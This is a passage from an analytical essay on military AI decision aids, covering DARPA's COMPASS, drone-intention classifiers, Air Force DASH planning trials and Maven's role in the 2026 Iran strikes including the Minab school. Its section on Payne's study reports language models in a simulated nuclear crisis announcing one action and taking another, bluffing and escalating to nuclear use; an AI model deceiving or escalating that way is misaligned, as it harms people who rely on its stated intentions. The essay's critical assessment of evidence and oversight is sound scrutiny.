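DARPA returned to the problem of intent in 2018 with COMPASS (Collection and Monitoring via Planning for Active Situational Scenarios). The programme dealt with "gray zone" activity, such as cyber intrusions, political pressure and proxy violence, which states use to pursue their aims without open war. Its manager, Fotis Barlos, said in Defense News' *DARPA to use artificial intelligence to help commanders in ‘gray zone’ conflicts* that the software would first work out what an adversary was trying to do, and then where, when and how. It would also suggest actions designed to provoke a revealing response.

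In December 2019, staff at US Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii spent three days using three prototypes. They worked through ten simulated days of events involving four actors and tried to identify as early as possible what each was up to. DARPA (2020) quotes a colonel who thought the tool could be extremely useful, but gives no figures for accuracy or speed. It says the main benefit was that the staff became familiar with the tool.

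Sandia National Laboratories ran a more informative evaluation. *The Grey Zone Test Range Integrated Urban Simulation Environment* (Kelic, Beyeler and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated city of about 500,000 people with working models of its power, food, fuel and transport. Adversaries followed year-long scripts to pursue their goals in the city. In one script, China tried to obtain land for a naval base. The scripts also included irrelevant events, such as storms and concerts, and deliberately misleading news.

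To score the software, Kelic and colleagues defined a goal precisely, as a state of the simulated city that the adversary wanted to bring about. This excluded aims such as global dominance, because nobody could detect them from events in one city. The definition also guaranteed that the true goal was among the possibilities the software was searching, which real analysts can't assume.

Four teams entered software, and the final estimates of three met the programme's targets for accuracy and precision, as well as the target for recall on at least one kind of hypothesis. Suppose the city has 100 possible states and the adversary wants any of ten. Software that names five of those ten and nothing else has 95% accuracy (the share of all states it judged correctly) and 100% precision (the share of named states that are right), but only 50% recall (the share of wanted states that it named). Recall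 is therefore the best guide to how much of the goal the software found.

More surprisingly, observing events in the city hardly improved the software's predictions. Recall improved over time for some of the programs, but no other measure did. Kelic and colleagues suggest that the programs may have given too much weight to the background information that all the teams received about each actor's habits. If so, the good scores came largely from information the software had before the first event, much as the starting figure largely determined the result of Hammond's threat calculation. Their other explanation is that the events did not contain enough information to identify the right answer.

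The probes didn't improve the estimates either. Kelic and colleagues attribute this to the short time the teams had to learn how to use them, and say the result doesn't show that probing is useless in general. The scripts may also have contributed, because a probe could uncover hidden data, such as a gas station's stocks, but an adversary following a script had little scope to reveal anything by reacting. The software also didn't detect that its probes were yielding little information. In a real confrontation, that could lead a commander to keep provoking an adversary without learning anything.

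DARPA said in 2020 that it was working to let the command test the prototypes on real data. DARPA's *Collection and Monitoring via Planning for Active Situational Scenarios* now lists the programme as complete and gives no results from such tests.

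## Tests of trained classifiers and language models

COMPASS dealt with conflicts that unfold over months. For aircraft and drones that may be seconds or minutes away, many researchers use classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new tracks into categories such as attack, reconnaissance, feint or withdrawal. Large language models, the software behind chatbots, are slower. Researchers have tested them in the role of national leaders in simulated crises, where each model must forecast its rival's next move.

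### From sensor readings to a label

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Enhanced Contrastive BiLSTM for UAV Intention Recognition Under Information Uncertainty*, describe a typical classifier of military drones' intentions. It takes in nine readings at each of 12 successive moments, including the drone's speed, height, distance, heading and radar status. The software fills gaps in the numerical readings with a smooth curve and puts everything on a common scale. A neural network then processes the series forwards and backwards, giving more weight to the moments and readings that proved informative in training. It calculates a score for each of six intentions and chooses the highest-scoring one as the label.

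In training, an algorithm compares the network's scores with the correct label for each example and adjusts the network to reduce the error. People don't have to write rules for what an attack looks like, but this also means an officer can't look up the rule that produced a label. The finished network is so small that an ordinary processor can do its roughly 900,000 arithmetic operations in about a millisecond, so nearly all the delay comes from collecting the 12 readings.

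*A GRU-Based Method for Predicting Intention of Aerial Targets* explains that these classifiers use a series of readings because data from a single moment can be deceptive. A drone pointing at a ship may only be turning, and the next few readings would show that. A longer series doesn't help if the pilot keeps up a pretence throughout.

The method also depends on the assumption, stated in *Air Combat Intention Recognition with Incomplete Information*, that an aircraft with a particular purpose has to follow certain patterns of position, speed, radar emission and manoeuvre. This is reasonable for a bomber on an attack run, but pilots fly feints to mislead opponents who rely on it.

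### High scores on familiar data

The classifier by Niu and colleagues labelled 98.25% of 3,200 test samples correctly and recognised 97.6% of the feints. The published rates imply that it missed 13 of 544 feints and 11 of 512 attacks, and wrongly labelled 12 other samples as attacks and 11 as feints. These counts are consistent with nearly all of these errors being feints mistaken for attacks or attacks mistaken for feints.

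Other classifiers have similar scores. *An air target intention data extension and recognition model*, which addresses the shortage of data on intentions, reports 98.73%. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework and Method for Intention Recognition to Counter Drones*, report more than 96% in simulations with four types of intention.

The meaning of such a score depends first on who or what assigned the labels. Niu and colleagues say that their labels capture the decision-maker's experience, so the network is learning to agree with an experienced person. If a feint fooled that person, they would label it "attack", and the network's score would rise if it repeated the mistake. Bhutia and colleagues' software labels a target hostile only if it is attacking and also belongs to a sufficiently dangerous type, so the label mixes intent with capability.

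The test data are also very similar to the training data. Niu and colleagues trained on 80% of the samples in each class and tested on the other 20%. *A Novel Air Target Intention Recognition Method Based on Sample Reweighting* points out that methods in this field generally assume the training and test data follow the same distribution, and that accuracy can fall when they don't. Enemy aircraft can't be expected to fly like those in the training data, and their pilots have good reason to fly differently if they know what the data contain.

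Missing data also lowered accuracy in the tests by Niu and colleagues, to 91.6% with 30% of the data missing, 73.3% with half missing and 45.6% with 70% missing. Filling the gaps with a smooth curve could hide a sharp turn, which may be the most informative part of the flight.

Enemies can also coordinate and adapt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attack Intent Recognition for Incoming Vehicles Based on Deep Learning*, divide a swarm engagement into one-on-one pairs and treat each as an independent event. This simplifies the calculation, but it fits badly with a raid in which one drone draws fire so that another can get through, because the first drone's purpose depends on what the second is doing.

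Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Multi-Target Behavior and Intent Prediction Under Incomplete Perception* that adversaries can change strategy quickly and hide from sensors. Their software for tracking ground vehicles fills long gaps in a track by finding past behaviour that resembles it. That is sensible if a vehicle has only passed behind a building. But if the crew is using the cover to do something new, the software will fill the gap with what similar vehicles usually did.

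### Drones on unfamiliar flights

*AeroIntent* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test. It used 22 flight programs for simulated drones, each with one of five intentions: transit, reconnaissance, probe, strike or escape. Each program ran in three settings with 15 combinations of drone and payload, which gave 990 flights. Chen and colleagues held back one whole program for each intention, because a random split would have put flights very similar to most of the test flights into the training set. Software that had learned from some kinds of strike therefore had to recognise another kind. They repeated the test with three different selections of programs.

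The labels came from the programs themselves, not from anyone's guess about what a drone was doing. Every payload appeared with every intention, so the software couldn't succeed by treating all armed drones as attackers.

The best classifier that used only the drones' tracks was right 67.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. An adapted version of the design by Niu and colleagues scored 49.8%, down from 98.25% for the original. The drop can't be attributed to unfamiliar flights alone, because the adapted version also received fewer kinds of reading and was trained on 576 flights instead of 12,800 samples. It does show that the original score is a poor guide to how the design will perform elsewhere.

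The worst results were on probes, in which a drone tests a boundary without committing to an impact. A probe is the closest of the five categories to a feint, though its purpose may be to see how the defence reacts rather than to mislead it. The best classifier that used only the radar track recognised four of the 135 probes in the test (3%). Chen and colleagues' own system recognised 33 (24%). It combines the radar track with a camera image and calculated descriptions of the flight, such as how directly the drone moved.

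The system had trouble recognising probes partly because its training set contained only one probe program. But the set also contained only one escape program, and the published figures imply that the system recognised about 73% of escapes. Probes therefore seem harder to tell from other intentions, as the theory would predict.

These results are for complete flights, but a crew would have to judge intent earlier, before a strike reached its target or a probe turned back. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with only the first part of each radar track, using a score that counts both misses and false alarms and gives each intention equal weight.

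| Share of radar readings seen | Chen and colleagues' system | Best track-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 44% | 47% |
| First 50% | 59% | 53% |
| First 75% | 67% | 57% |
| All | 70% | 62% |

The simulation also removed some difficulties that crews face. It identified which radar returns came from the drone and supplied the location of the area under threat. The drones also followed a script, like the adversaries in the COMPASS tests, so they could not react to a warning.

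The system did much better on strikes, recognising 94% of them even though they came from programs it had never seen. This is the best evidence here that a learned classifier could help a crew decide which drone to look at first. Its value would still depend on how many of the other drones it also labelled as strikes.

### How 95% accuracy can hide missed feints

In the data Niu and colleagues used, feints made up 17% of the samples and were slightly more common than attacks. Suppose a crew instead meets 1,000 tracks, of which only 30 are feints. The numbers in this example are invented.

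| True intention | Labelled attack | Labelled feint | Labelled other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 190 | 4 | 6 | 200 |
| Feint | 22 | 6 | 2 | 30 |
| Other | 12 | 4 | 754 | 770 |

The software correctly labels 190 attacks, six feints and 754 others. That is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%, but it misses 24 of the 30 feints. Software that never used the label "feint" could score as high as 97%. Averaging the success rates for the three rows would give 71%, which better reflects the problem, but only reporting each row separately shows it clearly.

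Feint labels are also less reliable when feints are rare, for the same reason that Patriot's alarms were in the earlier example. In the test by Niu and colleagues, 98% of the samples labelled as feints were feints. If the classifier kept the same error rates but only 1% of tracks were feints, about 70% of its feint labels would be right.

Even a fairly reliable feint label may not justify holding fire. In the table, four of the 14 tracks with that label are real attacks. By the earlier rule for when to fire, a crew that can only fire or hold should shoot at such a track if a missed attack is more than 2.5 times as bad as a wrong shot. A ship's captain would often think so. The label is more useful to a commander with time to decide where to send reserves, because reserves can be redirected, unlike a missile that has hit its target.

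### Language models as opponents

Chen and colleagues also tested a general-purpose language model that can process images, without training it for the task. They told it what each drone was carrying. It scored 20%, the same as guessing. The model was small, with about two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave three larger models a task closer to what they do well. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

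Every turn, each model assessed the situation in writing and forecast its rival's next action. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, described only in words, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne assigned each option a hidden number, from −95 to 1,000, and could therefore measure how far a forecast was from what the rival did.

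The classifiers were tested on drones that followed fixed programs, whereas these models faced a rival that could bluff and change its plans. The models' forecasts were often fairly close.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |
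| Average tendency | 6 points too high | 43 points too low | 55 points too high |

Payne's table gives these figures for the whole tournament, but the text gives the same average errors for the games without deadlines. The table is probably right, because it gives a total of about 650 forecasts, and two players forecasting once per turn would make 658 over 329 turns.

The scale makes some forecasts look better than they are. A model that predicted formal protests (3 points) when the opponent chose border incursions (50 points) would be within 50 points, while a single step at the top of the scale can be worth 150. Some forecasts were also easy. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons (125 points). That game supplied 80 of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 forecasts. Predicting "major conventional operations"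 (80 points) every turn would have been within 50 points of any option from economic warfare to that announcement.

A fairer test would compare the models with a simple rule, such as predicting that the rival will repeat its last move. Comparing the three models with one another is less informative, because each had to predict the moves of a different mix of rivals.

The large underestimates matter more than the averages. About 57 forecasts, or between two and three per game, were at least 200 points too low. An error that size could mean expecting all-out conventional war and facing a nuclear threat instead.

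### When the rival changed its behaviour

Several of the worst errors came in games with a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead in territory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude forecast that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear demonstration (250 points), but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities (850 points) and won.

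In another game, Gemini's written assessment included the possibility that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" was hiding preparations for a real strike. Its forecast, however, was only a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2's move ended in strategic nuclear war. An officer who read only the assessment might have thought the model had understood the situation.

That case also shows that forecasts of intent are hard to score. Payne included random accidents that could make a nuclear-level action more extreme than the player had chosen. GPT-5.2 had picked the option just below all-out nuclear war, and an accident raised it to all-out war. If Payne scored forecasts against what happened rather than what the rival chose, some of the errors reflect these accidents as well as poor judgement.

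Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels they exceeded its announcements 70% of the time. Opponents could see its announcements and actions from the previous five turns, yet according to Payne they did not adapt to this pattern.

Payne overstates the result in writing that the models "spontaneously" attempted deception, because every turn of the game included a public announcement and a private choice, which invites players to announce one action and choose another. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so Gemini's remarks about using its unpredictability as a tool may partly be role-play.

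Deception can be hard to identify even when the player's private reasoning is recorded. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign. Payne describes this as exploiting a reputation for restraint, but leaves open whether GPT-5.2 planned it or behaved differently as the deadline approached. A defender watching from outside would have even less evidence of intent.

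### What has changed since 2024

Payne describes two earlier studies. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their responses changed easily when the researchers framed the scenario differently. They also couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents.

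The last of these findings looks dated. Payne's models described GPT-5.2 as a habitual bluffer, Claude as opportunistic and Gemini as erratic, and he judged that these descriptions largely matched how each one played. The models also kept track of a rival over many turns, which Payne says the earlier studies didn't test. But the three studies used different games, so the set-up may explain some of the improvement.

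Aggression was still a problem. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Framing also still had a large effect. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur about 6% of the time. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, in some of which the nation's survival was at stake, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

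Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show how well the models would forecast a person, who might be more frightened of nuclear war or better at spotting a bluff. It also tested only three models, one of them from May 2025. Newer models may do better, and other researchers can check this because Payne has published the code.

Reading time would limit the models' use in air defence in any case. They wrote about 780,000 words in the tournament, or nearly 1,200 per player per turn. At 250 words a minute, an officer would need almost five minutes to read one turn's reasoning, far longer than the 77 seconds in the earlier missile example. A ship's crew could ask for the forecast alone, but could not then notice a contradiction like Gemini's.

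### What a field test would need

The strongest evidence of progress is that small classifiers respond almost instantly, one system recognised most strikes in unfamiliar simulated flights, and language models predicted a scheming rival's next move fairly closely more than half the time. Some tests have also become more demanding. But none of these results shows software inferring a real adversary's intent during an encounter, with its errors measured.

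An air force could test intent-recognition software more realistically without waiting for a war. It could give pilots in an exercise sealed orders to attack, feint, probe or fly past, record the software's label at the last moment when a ship could still act, and later check the label against the orders. In a second round, the pilots could study how the software works and try to fool it. The drop in accuracy between the rounds would measure how vulnerable the software is to opponents who adapt to it, which a fixed set of test data can't measure.

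The exercise would need at least 14 feints to show with 95% confidence that the software catches at least 80% of them, and more if the software missed any. RAID faced only nine feints in its published games. The organisers would also need to include many more harmless flights than attacks, and to report how many of the harmless flights the software labelled hostile.

Language models would need a similar trial against people. Experienced players could write down what they meant to do before each move, and the organisers could compare the model's forecasts with those of human analysts and with a simple prediction that players will repeat their last move. With the written plans, the organisers could distinguish wrong forecasts of intent from cases where a player changed course or something went wrong.

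Even a good result would leave some doubt about real encounters. Pilots in an exercise know that nobody will shoot at them, and their orders determine in advance whether they will attack, whereas an enemy pilot may decide during the approach.

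## Military trials of AI planning aids

Armed forces have already had serving crews try software that proposes actions for their own side. Such software can be useful even if it can't tell what the enemy intends. The US Air Force began a series of such trials, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in Las Vegas in April 2025. In each two-week sprint, several companies and a team of military programmers write software for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle.

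### One decision at a time

The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each sprint in 2025 focused on one of those 13 decisions.

| | DASH 1 (April 2025) | DASH 2 (July 2025) | DASH 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | What to do about an object, such as attack, rescue or resupply it | Which available weapon system suits a target best | Which routes, timing and supporting forces the plan needs |
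| Software teams | Four companies, one military team | Six companies, one military team | Six companies, one military team |
| Battle managers | American and Canadian | American | American, Canadian and British |
| Reported speed | Crews seven times as fast with the software | Recommendations in under 10 s | Plans in under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
| Reported quality | Software's error rate on par with people's | Software's accuracy on par with people's | 97% of the best system's plans viable, against 48% of people's |

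The battle managers first ran a simulated battle with their usual tools, and later similar battles with the new software. Henley (2025) reported for the Air Force, in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, that the software in DASH 1 dealt with more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions.

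Because the unaided run came first, practice may explain part of the gain. The Navy's display test and the RAID games avoided this problem by varying the order. A seven-fold gain in speed is probably too large to come mostly from practice, but a modest gain in accuracy could.

### Seconds for the software, minutes for the crew

Officials have given different speeds for the software tested in DASH 2. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software took less than ten seconds. Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that it produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. By those figures, the software was about 400 times as fast per plan. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team that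 runs the sprints, gave a sixteen-fold gain in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. His figure may include some of the time people spent using the software, though he described it as the machines' speed.

Commanders care about the time until a person has chosen a plan, and the gains are much smaller by that measure. In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger trial, called MASH, that linked tools for all three decisions. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and with the software could complete five or six in the same time, or roughly one every ten minutes. If the software took less than a minute of that, as in DASH 3, people used nearly all of the rest, and faster software would hardly help such a crew.

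Ten minutes is also much longer than the time available to decide in the earlier missile example. These aids are for planning strikes and moving aircraft, where a crew usually has longer.

### Three hundred options for one problem

In one hour of DASH 2, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. Reviewing all of one program's solutions within that hour would allow about three minutes per problem, or 0.6 seconds per solution. At five seconds per solution, the review would take about 25 minutes per problem and more than eight hours for all 20.

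Nobody can compare 300 options in three minutes, so the software ranks them by how well they fit the commander's stated intent, and the battle manager looks at the top of the list. Considering only the top five allows 36 seconds for each, which may be enough. But the ranking has then eliminated 295 options that no person examined. If it gives too little weight to the danger to a refuelling aircraft, the best plan might be ranked fortieth, and the battle manager would not see it.

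In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund calls this kind of arrangement "human-on-the-loop", meaning that the computer makes and sorts all the recommendations and the person makes some final decisions. Writers on autonomous weapons usually use the phrase to mean that a person can veto the machine's actions. Ohlund's battle manager must still give consent, but only to options the software has shortlisted.

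A large number of options doesn't guarantee much variety. Ten aircraft, six weapons and five release points make 300 combinations, but a commander might see only two or three real alternatives among them.

The Department of War reports that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid and that a single change to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. The higher figure is a projection, and correcting a known error nearly always improves the score on the same test. If it held, the change would cut the invalid options in a list of 300 from about 90 to fewer than 30. If errors fell at random, the top five options would include at least one invalid option 83% of the time at 70% validity and 41% of the time at 90%.

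Errors with a common cause would be harder to catch. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Claude gave the example of software that proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. An Air Force commander explained in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* that some answers were wrong because the service hadn't supplied weather data. Software without that data could fill all five top places with weapons that need a clear sky. An operator would have to check the forecast to rule them out, because comparing the options would not reveal the error.

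### 97% against 48%

Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best system's plans in DASH 3 were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people produced.

The Air Force hasn't published the number of plans behind these percentages. If they are proportions rounded to whole numbers, graders must have assessed at least 29 of the system's plans and 21 of the people's. Even samples that small would give 95% confidence intervals of about 83% to 99% for the system and 28% to 68% for people, assuming the plans were independent of each other. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

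But the Air Force compared the best of seven systems with typical human performance. If each system produced valid plans 90% of the time and graders checked 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 97% because of luck. That wouldn't close the gap with the human score of 48%, but the announcement omits the other systems' scores, which would show whether the software was generally good or one team did unusually well.

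The people also worked under harder conditions than usual. Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers deliberately took them outside their normal training and gave them an hour to solve problems involving space, naval and electronic warfare. They had about 20 pages to read beforehand and worked with unclassified substitutes for the data they knew. One of them was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

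The software received the same briefing, but the company with the 97% score had first standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. The score therefore reflects human preparation as well as the algorithm. In a war, people would have to repeat that work whenever the guidance or the data changed.

The grading is also open to doubt, because the announcement doesn't identify the graders or state whether they, like CADET's judges, were unaware which plans came from software. Staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand, which limited the role of weather and made DASH 3 a weak test of whether developers had fixed the best-known fault from DASH 2. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

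Graders judged the plans without anyone carrying them out against an enemy, so the 97% figure does not measure the chance that such a plan would succeed in battle.

### Checking a plan that one couldn't have written

The 48% figure also matters for oversight, because in the laboratory experiments people who couldn't do a task well were poor at catching an aid's mistakes. A crew whose own plans fail half the time may therefore struggle to spot the three bad plans in every hundred the aid produces. But wrongly rejecting a good plan does less harm than wrongly vetoing a shot at a missile, because another plan is already on the list, so a planning crew can be more suspicious of its aid than an air-defence crew can.

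Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-management programmes, spoke in favour of narrow uses at a conference in September 2025. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said operators can check the software in these uses because they still have a good idea of what the answer should look like. This is sensible, but much of the appeal of the DASH tools is that they suggest things operators wouldn't have considered. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that the trial made him think of satellites, ships and cyber operations as alternatives to aircraft, but that he wasn't trained to make full use of them. The software's most useful suggestions may therefore be the ones its user is least able to check. A specialist from another service could help, but consulting one would use up some of the time saved.

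The published results do not show how often crews caught a bad plan. MASH came closest, because the organisers asked operators to look for flaws in the software's reasoning and report them to the developers. The Air Force has not published how many flaws the operators found or missed. It could measure this in a later sprint by planting a few plans with known faults near the top of the lists.

### The trials of 2026

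Linking tools, as MASH did, can also compound their errors. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time, and any mistake makes the plan unsound, only 73% of plans will be sound. If each of the 13 battle-management decisions had its own tool that was right 97% of the time, 67% of plans would be sound. These figures assume that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them between steps. A person who checks the output of each step could therefore be more useful than one who sees only the finished plan.

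Ohlund told DefenseScoop in July 2026 that analysis of the MASH data was still under way and that early trends resembled the previous results (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). Henley describes a remarkable rise in the number and quality of plans during the second week but gives no validity rate.

The Air Force held another DASH sprint that month, under a crew leader from the Space Force. Henley writes in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the simulation and that participants saw their performance measurements in real time. The announcement includes none of those measurements. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected data in these trials, but no technical report with the methods and full results appears to be public.

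Ohlund said that the July sprint focused on "game theory" and gave crews problems with no perfect answer. This could mean that crews faced an opponent who responded to their moves. The 2025 scenarios also had an enemy side, but the published measures cover the speed, quantity and validity of the plans, not how they fared when the enemy changed its plans.

### A simulated enemy and a live one

The US Army is developing software that tests plans in simulated combat. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype in which two squads of about ten soldiers fight in a virtual village. The software learns by trial and error how the friendly squad should attack, and Corbett requires a result within six hours. The software gains 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and 0.45 for each enemy killed. It loses 0.5 for each friendly death, and another 5 if the whole friendly squad dies.

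With those values, an attack that kills all ten enemies but loses nine of ten friendly soldiers earns 5 points, before small adjustments for movement. A squad leader who saw only the recommended route wouldn't know that the software counted this outcome as a success. Corbett had not yet studied how such a tool affects leaders' workload and use of time, but planned to.

In April 2026, an Army brigade took part in an exercise in Louisiana against a live force that specialises in playing the enemy. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that his staff chose not to use language models to develop courses of action because the models don't really understand three-dimensional space. His judgement concerns the models his brigade used and may not apply to the specialised tools in DASH.

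Instead, the staff used the models to analyse the mission and draft orders. The staff could send a warning order, which tells units to start preparing, less than half an hour after receiving orders from the division. For one defensive battle, the battalions had their orders ready 72 hours ahead. Software also processed more than 25,000 reports from drones and other sources in ten days, or about one every 35 seconds. Bell did not say how many important reports the software missed.

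The battalions used the extra time to rehearse and build more obstacles, and their defence held against three simulated chemical attacks and an attempted breach by robots. No comparison brigade worked without the software, so it is impossible to tell how much of that success came from faster orders. But the AI did give people more time to plan against an opponent who could react, and it left the choice of plan to them.

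## What is known from use in war

Armed forces already use decision aids to choose targets in war, but they have published much less about the results than about their exercises. The Navy's investigation of the Gettysburg shootdown is a rare detailed account of a ship's air defences. The evidence on software that nominates targets on land comes from official statements, named individuals and unnamed officials. The unnamed officials supply most of the detail about mistakes, and outsiders can't check it.

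### What Maven does

The best-documented of these aids is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes it from public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished papers from Palantir, the company that builds it. Maven puts many sources of intelligence on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected 179 sources to it in 2024. Image-recognition models search satellite and drone pictures for possible targets, and a yellow box appears around each one. Analysts then have to confirm or correct the label. In the same program, a user can select a target, compare the distance, time and fuel for each weapon that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result.

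Most of this work is nominating and ranking targets, which takes minutes to days. The people who approve the targets therefore usually have far more time than a ship's crew facing a missile.

People can validate the labels in Maven, and CSIS infers from this that the system speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement. But being able to validate labels doesn't mean that people do it carefully, and the labels need checking. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites Defense Department data that put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%. The share of wrong targets could be much lower than that suggests if analysts discard the bad labels, or higher if many targets come from old records that nobody has checked.

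Software can also miss targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the others are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, but few people with experience of such software in combat have given a figure under their own names.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

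The best-known figure for Maven comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. Emelia Probasco reported in 2024 that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with about 20 people, matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in Iraq in 2003, which had more than 2,000 staff. Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed, but the passage that CSIS quotes describes a hundredfold cut in staff.

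Staff size matters for oversight because a smaller staff has fewer people to notice mistakes. However, most of the earlier staff's work may have been gathering data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before such software, people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that was true of the 2003 cell, its 2,000 staff did as much analysis as 60 people working on nothing else. Twenty people with Maven would have a third as much time for analysis, even if the software did all the gathering. They might use that time better, but the comparison measured output, not how many mistakes each group caught.

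### The first day of the war against Iran

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale when it attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Central Command reported 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* (2026). Senior officials said they relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in a statement reported by RTÉ that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that people would always decide what to shoot and when.

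These official statements establish that the military used Maven and that a person was supposed to approve each strike, but they don't describe what that person looked at. In March 2026, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* said it was unclear exactly how the military was using Maven in Iran. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book about Project Maven, told Democracy Now! that AI was not solely responsible for the thousand targets.

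The average time reviewers spent on each target is unknown, because nobody has published how many reviewers there were or how many hours they worked. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but twenty reviewers working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes per target, and staff could have approved many targets days earlier.

### The school in Minab

Two of the first day's missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. The Pentagon began an investigation in March but has not released its report. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) carries Bloomberg's reporting, based largely on unnamed officials involved in that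 investigation. It describes a series of failures:

- By 2017, new walls and entrances separated the school from the base. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but logged them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
- The government wanted an overwhelming first day, which left less time to settle the targets. With Maven, staff did in several minutes much of the work on target lists that had once taken hours.
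- The site, which the database still listed as a Guard facility, went into Maven with other candidates and emerged as a recommended target for the first day.
- Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they did.
- No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Cuts had reduced Central Command's team of specialists from ten to one, and planners did not involve the team.

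The staff mistakenly expected the software to warn them of such a problem, so they took the lack of a warning as reassurance. The software apparently wasn't checking for it. This error of omission is a form of automation bias that can occur without a software fault. A Palantir spokesperson said there was no evidence of a fault, and that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

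Former military officials told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame because people had supplied the old data. People did supply it, and a slower staff using the same database might also have struck the school. But people's mistakes can include relying on software for a check it doesn't make. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He was giving an outside opinion, although The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) also notes that nothing published shows that software chose the school on its own. Even if a person approved the strike, that would show little about whether the target was properly checked, because a person who approved it from its entry in Maven would have relied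 on the same incorrect data.

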